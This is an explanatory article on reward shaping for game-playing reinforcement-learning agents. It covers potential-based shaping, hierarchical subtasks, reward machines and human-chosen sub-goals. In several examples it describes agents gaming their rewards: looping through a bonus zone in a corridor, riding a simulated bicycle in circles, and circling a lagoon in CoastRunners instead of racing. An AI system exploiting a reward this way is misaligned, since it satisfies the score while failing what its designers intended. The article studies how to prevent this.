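# Human-designed strategies as rewards for game-playing agents: where splitting a game into sub-goals and zones helps learning and where it misleads

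## How a plan for playing a game becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, without being told which moves are right. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to get higher scores. Researchers have trained programs this way to play backgammon, Go, Dota 2, StarCraft II and many other games. In most of them, the outcome that matters, such as a win, comes only after a long series of decisions. Designers therefore often add rewards for intermediate steps, such as reaching a room or moving the ball upfield. These rewards express a human plan for how to play. They can help a program learn a game it otherwise could not, but they can also lead it to collect the added rewards without playing the game well.

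### States, actions and rewards

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything it interacts with, including the rules and any opponents. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. At each discrete time step t, the agent observes a state sₜ (such as the position on a board), chooses an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ, which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, with probabilities that depend only on sₜ and aₜ. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state and is usually a neural network in current systems.

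One run of the game from start to finish is an episode. The agent's task is to make its return as large as possible, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count more than late ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 0.37 at the start, and one that arrives after 1,000 steps counts for about 0.00004. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in a game that never ends. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, and winning counts toward that return only if the designer has included it in the rewards.

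A game with two sides also needs an opponent, which in self-play is the agent itself or an earlier version of it. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an early success, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played more than a million games against itself and was close to expert strength by 1995. In one opening situation it played differently from the experts, and a calculation of the probabilities showed that its move was better.

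*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go through 40 days of self-play. The program found the corner sequences that human players had refined over many centuries, and later replaced some of them with its own. Rewarding it for playing the human sequences might have kept it from replacing them.

### When the reward comes too rarely

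The simplest reward for a game is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. This reward is sparse, meaning that it comes only when the agent achieves or fails to achieve the true objective, which is what the designer wants. Its great advantage is that the designer doesn't need a theory of good play. Randløv points out that someone who knows only the rules of chess could in principle train a chess agent this way.

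Getting started is difficult because an untrained agent acts more or less at random. The learning algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely and those that led to low reward less likely. If every episode ends with zero reward, the algorithm has no basis for adjusting the agent's actions, and the agent, as Devidze explains, keeps acting at random until it stumbles on a reward. Suppose success takes 20 particular moves in a row, with four options for each move. A random agent would succeed on average once in 4²⁰ attempts, or about 1.1 trillion.

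Even when a reward arrives, the algorithm has to determine which actions led to it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Randløv gives the example of a simulated bicycle. The agent turns the handlebars back and forth, then receives a penalty because the bicycle has fallen over. Some of those turns caused the fall, and others may have delayed it. The method she describes gives each action a trace that fades exponentially and assigns credit or blame in proportion to it. She puts the typical half-life at about 35 steps, so an action 350 steps before the fall gets about a thousandth of the blame given to the last one, and many games run for thousands of steps.

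Sparse rewards fail when a beginner never reaches the goal by accident, but they can work well when every early attempt produces a signal. Randløv's agent learned to balance a bicycle from only a penalty for falling. It observed the bicycle's lean, the angle of the handlebars and how both were changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how to shift its weight. Averaged over 40 agents, it took about 500 falls to learn to stay upright for 1,000 seconds, the point at which training stopped. The penalty came in every early episode because a beginner falls almost at once (the longest ride in the first 151 attempts was seven metres). Self-play has a similar advantage in a game without draws, because every finished game has a winner.

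### Five ways to build a plan into training

A designer who knows the game can supply the missing signal by adding a shaping reward F for intermediate progress, so that the agent trains on the sum of F and the game's own reward. The designer can also divide the game into tasks with separate rewards, or change where the agent starts. All three methods rely on a decomposition, which is the designer's division of the game into sub-goals, zones or stages before training begins.

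The simplest shaping reward is a bonus b for an event, such as capturing a piece or picking up a key:

Fₜ = b if the event happens at step t, and 0 otherwise.

The designer has to choose which event earns a bonus and how large the bonus is. The agent can collect the bonus as often as it can make the event happen, which may be more often than the designer expected.

A zone bonus pays for reaching a marked region Z of the playing area, and a careful designer pays it only once:

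Fₜ = b if the agent enters Z at step t for the first time in the episode, and 0 otherwise.

Google Research Football, a football simulator, offers a one-time bonus for each of ten zones the ball reaches as it advances towards the opposing goal. This requires a record of which bonuses have already been given. If the agent cannot observe that record, it lacks information that affects its reward, and two situations that look identical to it can carry different rewards.

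Designers can also pay continuously for getting closer. With d(s) for the distance from state s to the goal and c for the price of a unit of distance, the reward is

Fₜ = c · (d(sₜ) − d(sₜ₊₁)).

The agent now gets a signal at every step, and it loses reward whenever it retreats. Straight-line distance is a poor guide in a maze, though, where the way out may begin by leading away from the exit. Some designers pay for approach but do not charge for retreat:

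Fₜ = c · max(0, d(sₜ) − d(sₜ₊₁)).

The two formulas agree for as long as the agent keeps moving forward. They come apart badly once it turns round.

A more thorough decomposition replaces the single reward with several. The designer cuts the game into stages, each a task in its own right, and the agent earns

rₜ = Rₖ(sₜ, aₜ) while stage k is active.

Devidze describes a formal version called a reward machine, a small diagram of stages, each with its own reward function. The agent moves between stages as it completes parts of the task. A designer may also train a separate policy for each stage. Either way, the designer has to decide when each stage ends and, very often, the order of the stages.

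The last method leaves the reward alone. In a curriculum the agent meets an ordered series of training situations, from easy to hard. For a game with a distant goal the designer can begin episodes close to the goal and move the start back as the agent improves:

s₀ is drawn from Pₖ, with k rising as the agent succeeds, and rₜ stays the same.

Here Pₖ is the probability distribution over starting positions at level k. The agent receives the real reward from the start of training. The curriculum changes only where the agent starts, not how it is rewarded, so the best policy for the full game stays the same. But the designer must be able to set the game up in any chosen position, and an agent that has practised from unusual positions may play badly from ordinary ones.

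In Devidze's comparison of reward designs, a sparse reward for success is easy to understand and keeps the task intact, but it gives the agent little to learn from. Hand-made sub-goal rewards are as easy to understand and far more informative, but they lose invariance, the guarantee that the best policy under the designed reward is also best under the original one.

### A corridor with a paying zone

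A small example shows how that guarantee can fail. An agent in a corridor earns a reward of +1 for reaching the far end, which ends the episode. The designer worries that the agent will never get that far by chance, so they add a reward of +0.1 each time it enters a zone along the way. The far end is five steps past the point where the agent enters the zone, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

Count from the step on which the agent first enters the zone. If it walks on to the end, it collects

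0.1 + 0.99⁵ ≈ 1.05.

If it steps out, steps back in and repeats this forever, it collects 0.1 on every second step:

0.1 + 0.1γ² + 0.1γ⁴ + … = 0.1/(1 − γ²) = 0.1/0.0199 ≈ 5.0.

Going in and out is worth nearly five times as much as finishing. The agent also never gains by stopping, because after any entry the rest of the loop is worth about 4.9, while walking to the end is worth 0.95. The best policy under this reward therefore never reaches the end of the corridor, even though the designer added the bonus only to get the agent there.

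A time limit would help only if it were very tight, because twelve entries already earn more than finishing does, and the twelfth comes 22 steps after the first. Shrinking the bonus works too, but finishing becomes the better choice only when the bonus falls below about 0.019, less than a fiftieth of the reward for finishing. This threshold depends on the length of the corridor and the discount factor, so a bonus that is safe in one version of the game may be unsafe in another. Giving the bonus only once per episode removes the loop, since a second entry then earns nothing.

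More training does not fix this problem, because a strong learner will find the loop and stay in it, whereas a weak one might miss it and reach the end by luck. The zone is also the first reward a beginner finds, as the designer intended.

### The bicycle and the boat

The agent in the corridor is reward hacking, meaning it earns a high reward through behaviour that fails the true objective. Dharna and colleagues distinguish cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the reward is reasonable but the agent exploits a glitch or a missing rule in the environment, though they say the boundary is fuzzy. The corridor is a case of the first kind, because the environment is sound and the reward is flawed.

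*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) calls two reward functions unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected return under one can never lower it under the other. The paper proves that, across all policies, including those that choose actions partly at random, this holds only if one of the two functions is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the agent has only a limited set of policies to choose from, so the result does not rule out every hand-made reward, but a designer cannot assume that one is safe.

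In an early example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent both to balance a bicycle and to ride it to a goal. A beginner that falls after a few metres will not reach a distant goal by luck, so they rewarded the agent for progress towards it. The agent began riding in a loop. As the study notes *Reward shaping* (2021) explain, there was no penalty for riding away from the goal, so the agent could ride away and be rewarded again for coming back.

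The one-sided distance formula can greatly over-reward riding in circles. Suppose the goal is one kilometre away and the agent rides its bicycle in a circle ten metres across. Each lap takes it ten metres closer to the goal, which earns reward, and then ten metres further away, which carries no penalty. Without discounting, a hundred laps earn as much as riding all the way to the goal, and the agent can keep circling for more. Discounting complicates the comparison, because a straight ride earns reward at every step and so accumulates it faster. The agent's trouble holding a course probably also contributed to the circling.

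If the agent had lost reward for retreating at the same rate as it gained reward for advancing, each lap would have summed to zero before discounting. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced such bugs to shaping rewards that are not a discounted change in a score given to each state. Shaping rewards of that form never alter the best policy.

The second case, which involves a game's own scoring, comes from OpenAI. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and they included the game in an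 internal benchmark for racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It kept catching fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

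According to OpenAI, the game's makers designed the targets and their points in this case, and the researchers mistakenly used the score as the reward. The makers had designed the scoring for people who already knew what a race was. A human player, as Dharna and colleagues remark, can treat the points as secondary to winning, but the agent was rewarded only for points. Accounts of the case are often unclear about who designed what. DeepMind (2020), for example, describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which can suggest that the researchers added them to help the agent.

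Clark and Amodei suggest several ways to restore the missing knowledge. An agent that learned by imitating people would tend to finish the course, because most people do. A little human feedback might also have stopped the circling.

Dharna and colleagues also conclude that an agent rewarded for collecting items along a path may not follow the path if the items reappear. The researchers could not have foreseen the problem with the lagoon from the reward values alone. They would also have had to know the layout of the course and how soon a target reappears. If each target had been rewarded only once per race, the agent could have collected only three rewards in the lagoon and would have had to go elsewhere for more.

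## When sub-goal rewards change which strategy is best

In the corridor and on the bicycle, the agent could earn an added reward, undo its progress for free and earn the reward again. Ng and colleagues found a way to prevent this in any game. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), known as its potential, and pays the agent the discounted change in that score at each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

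where s′ is the state that follows s. The potential can be closeness to a goal, the number of sub-goals completed or just a hunch about which positions are good. Whatever the designer chooses, a policy that is best under the game's own reward plus F is also best under the game's own reward alone, and the reverse holds too.

### Why the added rewards cancel

The proof follows an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to a last state s_N, and adds up the shaping rewards, each discounted back to the start:

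[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The opening bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the next one, multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term, and the sum collapses like a telescope until only its ends remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The left-hand term disappears in a game that never ends, because γᴺ shrinks to zero. If the game does end, the designer has to remove the term by setting the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases, F adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, whatever the agent does.

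The agent's actions don't affect where it starts, so shaping shifts every policy's return from a given start by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The gaps between policies also stay the same, so a policy whose return is 0.05 below the best before shaping is still 0.05 below it afterward.

In the corridor, let Φ be 0.1 inside the zone and 0 everywhere else. Entering the zone now gives a bonus of 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099, and stepping out gives a penalty of 0.1. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.099 and cancels the bonus. An agent that loops forever therefore gets a total of zero, while one that walks to the end gets 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95, the same as without the bonus.

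It is easy to forget the γ in the formula, and the distance reward described earlier, c · (d(sₜ) − d(sₜ₊₁)), leaves it out. If the corridor's designer did the same, the agent would gain 0.1 on entering the zone and lose 0.1 a step later, which discounting reduces to 0.099. Stepping in and out of the zone forever would then earn about 0.05 in total, which is harmless because the goal is worth 0.95. But if the zone had a potential of 3, looping would earn about 1.5, more than the agent could get by walking to the end, which would earn at most 1.1.

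Giving a bonus only once per episode removes the loop, but it can still change the best policy. Suppose the zone lies in a side passage, four steps off the route, and the agent is five steps from the end of the corridor. Going straight there is worth 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961, since the reward for the first step is undiscounted. Fetching a one-time bonus of 0.1 first is worth

0.1 × 0.99³ + 0.99¹² ≈ 0.983.

With the bonus, the best policy includes an eight-step detour that does nothing for the true objective. If a potential-based reward replaced the bonus, the detour would add no reward and take extra time.

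Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a shaping reward without the potential-based form can make a worse policy earn the most reward in some games. A designer who knows the particular game may still be able to use such a reward without changing the best policy, such as a repeatable bonus below 0.019 in the corridor. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies for a given task.

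Adding a potential-based reward is guaranteed not to change which strategy is best under the designer's original reward, even if that reward is a bad one. In CoastRunners, the game's own score made circling the lagoon better than finishing, and circling would still have been better with a potential-based reward added.

### When the episode ends

Failing to set the final potential to zero can undo the guarantee that shaping preserves the best strategy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the example of an agent one step away from two possible endings. One ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. If the agent's current state has a potential of 0 and the discount factor is γ, the good ending is worth 100 + 10γ with shaping and the bad one 1,000γ. The agent then prefers the bad ending whenever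 γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and designers almost always use a much higher discount factor.

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which strategy is best, because the agent's actions help decide which state is last. Setting the final potential to zero removes this term, so the last step subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. Omitting the shaping reward on the last step does not fix the problem, because the sum then stops one state earlier and leaves γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁), which also depends on the agent's actions.

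In games with a clock, a state in which time runs out is final for that episode and needs a potential of zero, even if it keeps its usual potential in episodes where play continues past it. Suppose the potential in a football game rises as the ball moves upfield. If it does not drop to zero at the final whistle, the agent gains reward for having the ball near the opposing goal at that moment, whether or not it scores.

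### A potential is a first guess

A guarantee about the best policy does not cover how soon an agent will find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed what shaping does during learning. Many algorithms keep a Q-value for each state and action, an estimate of the return that will follow. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the shaping reward F with one that receives no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies they behave identically. The designer's plan therefore works as a first guess that experience gradually corrects.

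The ideal potential Φ(s) is V*(s), the highest expected return available from state s. With Φ = V*, the best action in any state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent can tell them apart after a single step. A designer who knew V* would not need to train the agent, but Ng and colleagues suggest approximating it. They tested this on a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was the negative of the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves.

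In a harder version the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If the whole trip takes about t steps and the agent has picked up n flags, the potential is

Φ(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5)/5.

The potential Φ begins at −0.9t and rises by t/5 with each flag. The 0.5 in its formula reflects that an agent is, on average, about halfway to its next target. Φ contains a complete plan of ordered sub-goals, yet it cannot change which policy is best. The state has to include the flags collected so far because Φ must depend only on the state.

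A bad guess can slow learning a lot. If a dead end has a high potential, the agent may have to visit it many times before its estimates come down, and the theorem doesn't limit how many. Even a good guess doesn't help some algorithms. Grześ discusses R-max, which explores by assuming that every unfamiliar state leads to the highest possible return. If the designer sets the potential of unfamiliar states to zero, R-max explores exactly as it would without shaping, however informative the potential is elsewhere.

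### Several players

When several agents learn at once, the quality of an agent's policy depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore look at Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. Grześ reports that Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria if all agents share one potential. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved the same for agents that each have their own potential, and also showed that the potential-based form is necessary for a general guarantee. The single-agent argument carries over because, with the other players' policies held fixed, the remaining player's shaping rewards telescope as before.

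The potential of the final state can also change which outcomes are equilibria. In a two-move game described by Grześ, one agent first chooses between a safe path and a risky one. The safe path gives a reward of 9. On the risky path, the agents get 10 if they then pick the same action and lose 10 if they pick different ones. The equilibrium outcomes are 10 and 9. Losing 10 is not one because the agent that chose the risky path could have taken the safe one. But if the game ends after the second move and the losing state has a large enough potential, both agents will aim for that state, and shaping will have created a new equilibrium.

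Even when the designer does this correctly, the theorem guarantees only that the set of equilibria stays the same, not which one the agents will learn. The outcomes worth 10 and 9 both remain equilibria after shaping, and a poorly chosen potential could lead the agents to learn the one worth 9.

### The room with two doors

An agent with a shaping reward still learns from everything that happens after a sub-goal, because it maximises the return of the whole game. This is no longer true if the designer trains each stage as a separate task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) analyses the possible drawbacks of training stages separately.

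In MAXQ the programmer divides a game into a hierarchy of subtasks. Each one has a set of permitted actions, which may include calling other subtasks, and a condition that ends it. It also has a pseudo-reward, a number used only during learning that grades the state in which the subtask ended. In a taxi game, for example, the subtask for driving somewhere permits only moves north, south, east and west, so the agent cannot pick up a passenger until it has arrived. MAXQ estimates the value of calling subtask a from state s, as part of a larger task i, in two parts:

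Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

V is the reward expected while a is running, and C is the reward expected from then until i is complete.

Splitting a task into subtasks helps because each subtask can ignore details that do not affect it. The best route to a place often does not depend on what a robot is carrying, so the robot can learn the route once and reuse it. In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when the subtasks ignored irrelevant details. When they did not, MAXQ performed about as well as an earlier hierarchical method, or worse.

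Splitting a game into subtasks may lead the agent to learn a worse policy. Dietterich calls a policy hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest return of all policies that the hierarchy permits. Such a policy may still be worse than the best policy in the game, which the hierarchy may rule out. MAXQ is designed to meet a weaker standard, recursive optimality, which requires only that each subtask's policy be the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it calls.

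His example is a room with two doors. The agent has to reach a goal in the next room, and each step gives a reward of −1. Suppose the near door is 2 steps from the agent and 9 from the goal, while the far door is 4 steps from the agent and 3 from the goal. The programmer defines one subtask for leaving the room and another for reaching the goal, and sets the pseudo-reward to zero at both doors. An agent trained only to leave the room takes the near door, because its total reward is −2 there and −4 at the far door. It then follows the shortest path to the goal, but the whole trip takes 11 steps instead of the 7 it would take through the far door.

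Both subtasks already have their best policies, so further training won't help. The loss also has no upper limit. The agent would still choose the near door if it opened 90 steps from the goal. The hierarchy permits the seven-step route, and a hierarchically optimal policy would take it.

A pseudo-reward of −9 at the near door and −3 at the far one solves the problem, because the totals become −11 and −7. Zero is the right final value at the end of a game because nothing follows, but it is wrong at a door, where the game continues, unless both doors are equally good. To choose the right numbers, though, the programmer has to know how the rest of the game will go. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin (1995) that starts with guesses and revises them until it converges to a hierarchically optimal policy. It has to solve the subtasks repeatedly, however, and isn't always faster than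 learning the game in one piece. In his own experiments, Dietterich used zero for every acceptable ending and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for the others. This worked well in the tasks he tried, although it does not distinguish between two acceptable doors.

A programmer can also easily end a subtask in the wrong place. Suppose the agent can move west as well, and the second room's subtask ends when the agent either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the agent walks back into the first room. The subtask for leaving the first room then returns it to the second, and the agent loops between the rooms forever. Counting only the goal as success fixes the problem here, but Dietterich warns that such mistakes can be hard to avoid in more complex games.

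### Reward machines

A reward machine keeps ordered sub-goals within a single task. The designer lists, for each stage, the events that move play to another stage and the reward for doing so. For the grid with four flags the list could read:

u₀ → u₁ on picking up flag 1, reward 0
u₁ → u₂ on picking up flag 2, reward 0
u₂ → u₃ on picking up flag 3, reward 0
u₃ → u₄ on picking up flag 4, reward 0
u₄ → end on reaching the goal, reward 1

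Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and gives no reward. The agent observes the game state s and the current stage u, and chooses its actions based on both. A reward that depends on past events then becomes an ordinary reward on the pair (s, u). A stage variable can also record which one-time zone bonuses the agent has already received.

Because the pair (s, u) is a state like any other, the designer can give later stages a higher potential and keep the guarantee. The two-door problem comes back if the designer trains a separate policy for each stage and rewards it only for reaching the next one, because that policy will learn to use the near door. An agent will learn to use the far door if its estimate of the value of finishing one stage includes the reward it expects to earn in the next.

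A reward machine requires a designer who can name the events that matter and a program that can detect them. If the program misses an event, the agent stays in the wrong stage. The designer must also know which orders are acceptable. In the flag game the rules fix the order, so the machine doesn't exclude any way of winning. But when the order is only the designer's idea of good play, and the final reward comes at the end of the chain, an agent that wins by skipping a stage gets no reward for the win. The designer can add branches for other orders, but their number grows quickly. Ten sub-goals in a fixed order need 11 stages, counting the one before the first sub-goal. If the agent can complete them in any order, the machine needs a stage for every possible set of completed sub-goals, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 stages.

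### Sub-goals from ordinary people

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked people without special training to supply the sub-goals. From these they built the potential Φ = η · c, where c is the number of sub-goals the agent has reached so far, in order, and η is a constant. The potential rises at each sub-goal and stays at that level until the agent reaches the next one.

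The experiments used three tasks. In four-rooms, an agent walks through a small grid of rooms joined by hallways. In pinball, it pushes a ball past obstacles to a target. In the third task, a simulated robot arm picks up a box and moves it. Ten people marked two sub-goals each for four-rooms and pinball, and five others described in writing how they would teach the arm. All five gave the same two steps, reaching the box and then grasping it.

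For comparison, Okudo and Yamada trained agents with randomly placed sub-goals, agents with no shaping, and agents with people's sub-goals but a simpler potential. This potential is η while the agent is at a sub-goal and 0 everywhere else, like the zone in the corridor. The table shows the average training time needed to reach a set standard.

| Task and standard | People's sub-goals | Random sub-goals | No shaping | Simpler potential |
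|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-rooms: episodes until the agent needs under 50 steps | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
| Pinball: episodes until it needs under 1,000 steps | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm: training rounds until 60% success | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

Okudo and Yamada conclude that people's sub-goals sped up learning and were more useful than random ones, but their significance tests only partly support this. In pinball, shaping with people's sub-goals beat no shaping at three of the four standards they set, but so did shaping with random sub-goals, and the two did not differ significantly. In four-rooms, neither kind of sub-goal was significantly faster than no shaping. People's sub-goals significantly beat random ones only for the robot arm at the 60% standard, and there they were not significantly faster than no shaping.

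The random sub-goals may have done well because many of them were useful. Okudo and Yamada estimate that about 65 percent of randomly chosen states in four-rooms were on an optimal path, compared with about 20 percent in pinball and none for the robot arm. If so, a person's knowledge would matter most in tasks where a random sub-goal is almost certain to be useless.

The simpler potential did worst in four-rooms, although it has the form that the theorem requires. After 1,000 episodes, agents using it still needed 552 steps on average, compared with 25 for agents without shaping. Okudo and Yamada report no significant difference in final performance because results varied so much between runs, but agents using the simpler potential were significantly slower to reach every performance standard in that task. The likely reason is that the shaping penalizes an agent more for leaving a sub-goal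 than for staying there, so an agent that has yet to find the goal learns that leaving is bad. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.01 for leaving and only 0.0001 per step for staying.

The size of η also mattered. The best value was one hundredth of the goal reward in both four-rooms and pinball, while a value as large as the goal reward could make learning worse in four-rooms. Finding these values required trying several, so the sub-goals alone were not enough.

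### Experts who reward the wrong thing

People trained in reinforcement learning also make mistakes when designing rewards, even for a very small game. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people design rewards for an agent in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The aim is to maximize the number of steps, out of 200, in which the agent isn't hungry.

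Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. All the available algorithms could learn from a plain reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but 97 percent of the participants still added shaping.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well at the real task as the best policy under the plain reward. For 53 percent of the rewards, it did worse in at least one arrangement of food and water. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed this check when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

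One participant chose −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. These rewards are in a sensible order, and they work when food and water are in adjacent corners. But an agent that stays beside the water and never eats gets about 0.5 per step. An agent at the food gets about half a point more per step for roughly ten steps, until it becomes thirsty, so a meal adds about 5 points. It then has to walk back hungry and thirsty, which loses about half a point per step compared with staying at the water. In the small version of the grid, food and water are three to nine steps apart. At nine steps, the walk back uses up most of the gain, and the agent will usually have become thirsty before it reaches the food, so the best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and go hungry.

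Most participants (83 percent) described ranking the conditions from best to worst and giving each a number to match. Only 30 percent mentioned that the agent would add up the rewards over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty designs. The corridor's designer made the same mistake.

The study may overstate how often experts would go wrong with more time and freedom. Participants could reward a condition but not a change from one condition to another, so they could not have used potential-based shaping. They could also win a small bonus if their trained agent was among the ten best, which encouraged good training results more than correct rewards. The check also used each participant's own discount factor, so a poorly chosen one could make reasonable rewards fail. On the other hand, real games have far more than four conditions, which could make mistakes more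 likely.

A designer who adjusts a reward by trial and error until the agent does well may be fitting it to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 107 of the participants' rewards and found that the ranking of the rewards under one algorithm was usually a poor guide to their ranking under another. One reward led to about 232,000 steps without hunger during training with the DDQN algorithm and 107 steps with A2C. An experiment that compares a designed reward with a plain one using a single algorithm may therefore produce a different result if the algorithm is changed.

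## RoboMaster: paying robots to reach a two-against-one position

The RoboMaster AI Challenge is a student contest in which two teams of two autonomous robots shoot projectiles at each other in an arena. In *NeuronsMAE*, a simulator of the contest by Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), a team wins by destroying both enemy robots or, if time runs out first, by having done more damage. In *Tactical Reward Shaping*, Zhang and Rosendo (2019) trained robots for this contest by rewarding them for reaching a position where both could shoot at the same enemy. They expected that position to lead to wins, but gave no reward for winning itself.

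They start from the fact that every team buys the same robots from the manufacturer, DJI. Two identical robots that shoot at each other lose health at the same rate and are destroyed together, so a team has to outnumber an enemy to gain anything. Suppose every shot hits and one robot needs 20 seconds to destroy another. Two robots firing at one enemy destroy it in 10 seconds and lose half a robot's health between them. If the other enemy then arrives alone, they destroy it in another 10 seconds, lose another half a robot's health, and win. But if both enemies are in range from the start and fire at the same robot, each side loses one robot after 10 seconds, leaving the survivors evenly matched. The plan therefore works only if the second enemy stays out of the fight.

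### The arena as a grid

Zhang and Rosendo simulated the arena as a grid of 32 by 20 cells, each of which is a wall, empty or occupied by a robot. DJI's rules for the 2018 contest specify a field of 5 by 8 metres, which would make each cell about 25 centimetres across. At each step a robot moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays still. Its network receives eight numbers, the coordinates of the four robots. The walls never move, so the designers left them out of the state, and the agent has to learn where they are by trial and error.

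The real robots locate enemies with lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and share what they detect. If an enemy is hidden, they use its last observed position. The simulation doesn't model shooting, so any enemy within a fixed range counts as under attack.

Zhang and Rosendo considered rewarding a robot when an enemy lost health, which is closer to the true objective. They decided against it because reading the enemies' health displays by camera during a match was too difficult. But an agent needs its reward only during training, and a simulator can track health without a camera, although they would have had to add a model of shooting to theirs.

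### The stag hunt

To encourage cooperation, Zhang and Rosendo borrowed the stag hunt from game theory. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a less valuable hare, which one hunter can catch alone. In the arena, the stag is the enemy the team wants to attack and the hare is the one it wants to avoid. The table shows what one robot gets, depending on its own choice and its partner's.

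| | Partner attacks the stag | Partner attacks the hare |
|---|---|---|
| Robot attacks the stag | 3 | 0 |
| Robot attacks the hare | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the partner attacks the stag. Attacking the stag is worth 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p on average, and attacking the hare is worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p. The stag is the better choice when 3p > 1 + p, or p > 1/2, so a robot should attack it only if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to do the same. Both robots attacking the stag is an equilibrium. Both attacking the hare is also an equilibrium, since a robot that switched to the stag alone would get 0 instead of 1.

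The table fits the hunting story better than it fits the contest. Two hunters who both go for hares can chase different ones, but two robots that both go for the second enemy must attack the same one. This puts them in a two-against-one position, yet each gets 1 instead of 3. The payoffs therefore favour agreeing on one particular enemy, and Zhang and Rosendo do not explain how the team should pick it.

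Training used only part of the table. The robots earned extra reward when both attacked the stag and nothing for attacking the hare. The paper does not give the size of the extra reward.

### The distance reward and its penalty

A reward paid only when the stag was in range came too rarely for the robots to learn much from it, so Zhang and Rosendo added a reward for closeness:

r₁ = −(distance from robot to stag) / (arena length + arena width).

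On this grid the divisor is 52 if distances are in cells. A robot 26 cells from the stag gets −0.5 at each step, and one 5 cells away gets about −0.1. The distance rewards described earlier depended on the change in distance, whereas r₁ penalizes the distance itself at every step. A robot can't gain by retreating and coming back, and does best by getting close quickly and staying there. The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't help here, because the robots had no underlying reward for winning.

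Robots trained on r₁ took the shortest path to the stag, which led close past the hare and into its fire. Zhang and Rosendo therefore added a penalty, so that the full reward became r₂ = r₁ + penalty, with

penalty = −(distance from robot to hare) / (attack range).

The minus sign is a problem because, as printed, the penalty grows as the robot moves away from the hare, so the robot would earn more by approaching it. With an attack range of 8 cells, for example, being one cell closer to the hare would add 0.125 to the reward per step, compared with only about 0.019 for the stag. Yet the path Zhang and Rosendo report for r₂ keeps clear of the hare, and they call it safer.

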